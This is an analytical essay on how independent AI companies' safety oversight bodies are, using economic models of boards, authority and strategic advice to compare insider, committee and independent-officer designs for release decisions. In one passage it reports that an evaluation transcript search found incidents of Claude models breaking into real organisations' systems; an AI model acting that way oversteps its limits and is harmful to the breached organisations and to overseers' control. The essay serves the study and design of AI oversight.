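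In November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all. This ruling seemed to go against its own interest, but a company that sells shares can be sued for leaving out something important, so its lawyers may have insisted on the disclosure. Some investors may even have welcomed the news, since a model that speeds up research is valuable. The reversal counts a little in favour of Anthropic's honesty, but it is almost no evidence of whether the RSO is independent of Amodei, who shares responsibility for such rulings.

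### Records that would allow a proper test

Outsiders would not need the minutes of every meeting. Six kinds of record would settle much of the uncertainty.

| Record | What outsiders could judge from it |
|---|---|
| Reviews held, and which releases counted as major | Whether two objections are many or few |
| Objections, with the length of each delay and what changed | Whether objecting cost the company anything |
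| Models withdrawn or repaired before review | How many bad models reached the committee |
| Dissenting votes | Whether members ever disagreed with one another |
| Recusals | Whether members with a tie to the outcome stepped aside |
| Overrulings | How often the leadership rejected advice to delay |

The last record matters most for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. If its members recommended ten delays and OpenAI's leadership rejected eight, the group would look independent but the leadership would not. Anthropic could publish how often its Responsible Scaling Officer refused a plan that Amodei supported, and how often the board and the trust have voted on a Risk Report. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how its Safety and Security Committee required precautions or delays, and to release the board document that defines the committee's authority.

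A committee has good reasons to keep its discussions private. Directors speak more freely if they do not expect their doubts to be published, and an account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals. Yet Kolter's testimony that there had been two formal requests does not seem to have harmed anyone. A company could publish yearly totals of such requests, and delay publication by a year if the numbers were so small that readers could guess which model was involved.

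Dissent is the hardest of these to measure because people may not voice it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The three then wrote an open letter to the board, the SSC and the SAG, among others, asking OpenAI to protect open discussion of safety and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. They warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly.

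OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot check either account. The SSC could examine the dismissals and publish its findings. A finding against management would be strong evidence of independence, while a finding in management's favour would persuade people only if the SSC gave its reasons.

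Publishing total objections and delays could also tempt people to inflate them. A committee that wanted to look strict could object to trivial faults, and management could announce an unrealistic launch date so that the committee could postpone it. Publishing the length of each delay and the reason for it would make this harder.

The outside assessors now starting work at OpenAI could provide a better test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and that OpenAI expects public reports from them. An approval reveals much more about a committee's independence if a competent outsider had already found a serious fault in the model. If an independent committee would object to 80% of such models and a captive one to 10%, three approvals in a row would be about 91 times as likely from the captive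 committee, which is much stronger evidence than ten ordinary approvals would give. The reports would have to give the date on which the SSC received each finding, to show whether it knew of the fault before it voted.

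## What independence costs in expertise and information

A safety officer with no shares, no friends among the researchers and no part in building the models would pass most tests of independence. She would also know less about a new model than almost anyone else at the company, and the researchers might tell her less than they would tell another researcher.

### The case for insiders

When a developer finishes a model, the people who trained it are the only experts on it. Suppose a test finds that the model cannot complete one step of a cyberattack. A researcher may remember that an earlier version completed the same step a month before with a different tool. If the testers examined only the finished version, their report would not mention this, and an outsider might read the whole report and not know to ask about it.

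True statements can also mislead an outsider. A team that ran 12 tests can describe the nine reassuring ones at length and put the other three in an appendix, which an experienced tester would read first. An inexperienced officer can also halt a model over an alarming transcript that turns out to result from a quirk of the test. After two or three such mistakes, researchers will look for ways to bypass the officer.

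Researchers also confide more readily in colleagues whose judgement they respect. If they see a safety officer as a kind of police, the officer may have a veto but seldom hear about problems that would justify using it.

Events in 2026 partly support this case. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Few outsiders could have run that search. But Anthropic's staff already had the transcripts and searched them only after a rival's disclosure.

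Insiders need to gather and explain the evidence. Whether they should also make the decision depends on how much of their knowledge would reach another decision-maker. Economists have studied this question for decades.

### Why a manager may tell a strict board less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors a chief executive. If he tells the directors more, they give better advice but are also more likely to overrule him, and he values control.

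Suppose, with invented figures, that a chief executive gets advice worth $2 million to him if he shares what he knows with the board, and that losing control of a decision would cost him $50 million. With a friendly board, sharing adds one percentage point to the chance that the directors overrule him, which costs him $500,000 on average, so he shares. With an independent board, it adds ten points and costs him $5 million on average, so he keeps quiet.

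In their 2005 draft, Adams and Ferreira found that a chief executive shares his information with the board only if its independence does not exceed a certain level. Shareholders may therefore do best with a less independent board than they would otherwise choose. But if the directors can often learn the facts without him, shareholders may prefer a fully independent board, even though he will not share his information with it. So a board with its own analysts has less to lose by being stricter.

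Adams and Ferreira argue that ordering a chief executive to tell the board everything may not work, because part-time directors may not know what information they need and so cannot tell when he has held something back.

Another remedy is to have one body advise and another monitor, so that an executive can confide in the advisers without helping the monitors. OpenAI's arrangement loosely resembles this: the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises the leadership, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees it. The SSC would still need its own way to learn what the SAG knows.

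Anthropic's trustees advise executives and seldom have a vote on a release, so executives risk little by being frank with them. Giving the trustees more power over Risk Reports would strengthen their oversight, but it might also make executives less candid when briefing them, which is a reason to give the trustees direct access to evidence at the same time.

The theory is plausible but hard to confirm. Adams and Ferreira concede that it would be difficult to test how much managers tell their boards. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, in a survey of research on boards, add that a board's membership and its actions are hard to study separately. For example, a company in trouble might both appoint stricter directors and have more to hide. Its managers might then tell the board less because of the trouble, not because the directors are strict.

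### Formal authority and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows little about a proposal has the right to overrule it, but she will usually approve it for fear of choosing something worse, which gives her subordinate real authority.

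Suppose a committee formally decides on every proposal from the head of research, but has time to understand only one in ten, while he understands nine in ten. The committee makes up its own mind in 10% of cases. In another 81%, it approves his proposal without understanding it. In the remaining 9%, neither side knows enough and the proposal does not go ahead.

Subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded or a decision is urgent. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee probably faced both conditions when the company launched five models in about two months. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp them. A safety committee should therefore start asking questions while a model is still being trained.

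An honest summary can still shift control of a decision to the people who wrote it. Deimen and Szalay analysed a case in which one division truthfully reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them. The other division accepts the advice as given, so the informed division gets the decision it wants regardless of who formally decides.

Close supervision also has a drawback, because a testing team that expects the officer to overrule it has less reason to investigate carefully. Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates may tell a superior less if her goals differ sharply from theirs, and that answering to a superior with similar goals can encourage them to share what they know.

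An uninformed superior approves proposals only if she expects them to benefit her on average. A committee that thought most releases dangerous would therefore refuse any it did not understand. If a release needs the committee's approval, the head of research has a reason to make sure that the members understand the evidence. He benefits from their ignorance if the release goes ahead unless they halt it.

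### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from a better-informed adviser who wants something different in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Kono and Kandori corrected the proof of the main theorem but confirmed the theorem in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (2021).

In the simplest version, applied to a safety ruling, a model's danger is a number θ between 0 (harmless) and 1 (extremely dangerous), with every value equally likely. The adviser, who leads research, knows θ, but the decider, a safety officer, has no evidence of her own. She chooses the strength of the safeguards, *y*, and wants it to equal θ. Her loss is (*y* − θ)², so large errors count much more than small ones.

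The adviser wants weaker safeguards than she does, by a fixed amount *b*, the preference gap, so his loss is (*y* − θ + *b*)². Both know *b*. Talking does not itself add to his loss, and she cannot check what he tells her.

He cannot credibly report the exact value of θ. If she believed his numbers, he would subtract *b* from each one. She would expect this and add *b* back, so he would subtract more. He can credibly say only that the danger falls within some range.

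With *b* = 0.2, he can credibly tell her only whether the danger is below or above 0.9. She then sets safeguards at the middle of the range he reports, which is 0.45 or 0.95. If the danger is exactly 0.9, he wants safeguards of 0.7, which is 0.25 away from both. He prefers 0.45 for any safer model and 0.95 for any more dangerous one, so he has no reason to lie.

In general, each range must be 4*b* wider than the next more alarming one. If there are *N* ranges and the narrowest has width *w*, the widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* must be positive, the maximum number of distinct messages is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

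At *b* = 0.05, he can use up to three different messages, because the left-hand side must be below 1, and it is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four. At *b* = 0.2, he can use up to two. At *b* = 0.25, the left-hand side is exactly 1 for two messages, so he sends the same message whatever he knows, and she learns nothing from it.

The ranges are widest for the most reassuring messages. At *b* = 0.05, they are 0 to 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87 and 0.87 to 1. The officer can treat a warning from the head of research as fairly precise, but a reassurance could mean that the model is anywhere from harmless to the middle of the scale.

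The table compares her typical error when she relies on his advice with the error if he decides instead. The figures are square roots of the average squared error, from a formula that Adams and Ferreira restate.

| Preference gap *b* | Credible messages | Typical error if she decides on his advice | Error if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
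| 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

When the gap is small, this is a serious argument for letting the insider decide. At a gap of *b* = 0.05, taking the decision away from him more than doubles the error. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found more generally that a decider should delegate to a better-informed agent unless the conflict between them is too large relative to her uncertainty. It also found that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

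But the limit applies only to claims she cannot check. If she sees the test results and understands them, she can set the safeguards correctly, however large the gap. If she knows a result exists, she can also treat a refusal to show it as bad news. The employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September 2026 could help in this way, provided the evaluators report directly to whoever decides.

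### Yes-or-no decisions and other departures from the model

A release is often closer to a yes-or-no decision than to a choice of degree. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies such decisions, and its result is less favourable to insiders.

Suppose half of all models are safe to release, and releasing a dangerous model harms the public three times as much as releasing a safe one benefits it. A test gives each model a score from 0 to 1. Higher scores are steadily more common among safe models, and lower scores among dangerous ones. An officer who saw the scores would release models that scored 0.75 or higher, including about 6% of the dangerous ones.

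Suppose she hears only a recommendation from a head of research who gains twice as much as the public from a correct release. He recommends release at 0.6 or above. She follows his advice because the models he recommends are worth releasing on average. She therefore releases 16% of dangerous models. The result would be the same if he decided himself. If he gained four times as much as the public, he would recommend release at 0.43 or above, and she would do best to ignore him and release nothing.

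An independent decider who has only the insider's word to go on changes the outcome only when the insider's bias is extreme. Garfagnini and colleagues found that a decider with evidence of her own should hear the insider's recommendation and then decide herself. This works better than letting the insider decide. It also works better than requiring both to agree, because an insider who knows that the decider must also approve has less reason to be careful.

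That last result suggests a risk at Anthropic, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must both approve a Risk Report and each may rely on the other to catch mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because the decider in the theory is unbiased, while both of the deciders at Anthropic may have large stakes.

Several of Crawford and Sobel's assumptions may also fail at an AI developer. The officer may not know how far her adviser's interests differ from hers, especially if she does not know what shares he owns. But she can talk to him more than once, and he may lose his reputation or his job if he lies. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews work in which repeated conversation, a mediator or a penalty for lying lets the adviser convey more information.

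A mediator does not have to be neutral. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes how a mediator whose bias is opposite to the adviser's can improve advice so much that, for some preference gaps, using the advice works better than delegating the decision. A head of safety known for excessive caution might therefore be a good person to pass the researchers' findings to a committee.

Real advice could also be worse than the advice in Crawford and Sobel's model. The adviser in their model knows the truth and chooses to be vague, whereas the advisers in the company valuation experiments came to believe their own slanted figures. A head of research may likewise give an officer a precise but wrong number and sincerely believe it.

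Insiders also choose what to investigate. According to *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who makes the decision himself gathers the information he needs for his own preferred choice, but in some cases an expert who advises someone else gathers information that is equally useful to himself and the person he advises. A head of research who decides whether his own models are safe may never run a test that a safety committee would have asked for.

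### Three designs compared

| | Insider decides | Insider recommends to an independent committee | Independent officer with her own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Highest | High in the recommendation, usually lower on the committee | High if she can recruit people who have trained frontier models |
| Information | Test results and informal doubts | What the insider includes, unless the committee has its own access | Test results, but probably fewer informal doubts |
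| Speed | Hours | Days or weeks | Hours to stop work, days to approve it |
| Bias | The insider's own | Slanted advice and the members' outside ties | Loyalty to the company, or a career interest in caution |
| Closest developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | None |

An insider who makes safety decisions still has all the conflicts of interest that come with his shares and his research. Anthropic comes closest to this arrangement, particularly if Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, is still its Responsible Scaling Officer. The arrangement works well for routine decisions, such as a small update to a model already on the market, where the insider and the public want nearly the same thing.

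OpenAI comes closest to the committee design, although its leadership makes the decision and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the result. Under the committee design, the insider no longer makes the final decision but still judges their own work when making a recommendation. Committee members can also have conflicts of their own. Most SSC members, for example, sit on the company's board. Two SSC members are machine learning specialists, which shows that independent overseers can have technical expertise.

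A safety officer with her own staff would not be judging models she had built. Paying her in cash rather than equity and protecting her from dismissal would also remove most of her personal stake in a release. She could still become too friendly with the researchers, or too cautious. No developer is known to have such an officer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the power to make safety decisions but isn't required to be independent. The risk executive in the EU's code of practice is separate from research but may lack that power.

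This design seems the best of the three for rulings close to a threshold, provided that the staff can inspect the model and its test results directly. The officer might be a respected researcher who has permanently left research. She would still have friends among the researchers, but she would have no targets to meet and would know which parts of a technical report to check first. The head of research should present his case to her in person.

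The board could also reduce bias by stating in advance how much risk it will accept. Insiders would then estimate the risk without deciding how much is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in their 2025 frameworks. They point out that a company without a stated limit sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, which makes the limit hard for outsiders to examine.

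### Published proposals for internal checks

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two bodies to supervise models that companies use internally, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. They would use technical monitoring and human review to enforce the company's safety framework and its rules on who may use a model. Pairing a board with dedicated staff could solve the problem of a board that has authority but no information. The researchers, most of them from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, call the proposal a "first prototype" and acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies currently manage internal use.

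Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a smaller step that would work even where an insider still makes the decision. A company would name the person responsible for each consequential decision. Someone whose pay and promotion did not depend on the decision would challenge it beforehand, and a record would show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. An outside supervisor with the power to stop the work would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. The company would also publish how long it spent building its systems and how long it spent checking them.

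They describe this as "a start, not a solution". They warn that a record achieves little if it cannot lead to correction or penalty. A company that logs the challenge afterwards shows only that it heard the dissent, they add, not that the dissent could have changed anything. They also want reviews to judge the quality of a decision, not its outcome, since a surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

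The challenger would need some of the same access as an independent officer, because someone who has read only the head of research's summary can object to his reasoning but not to a test result he left out.
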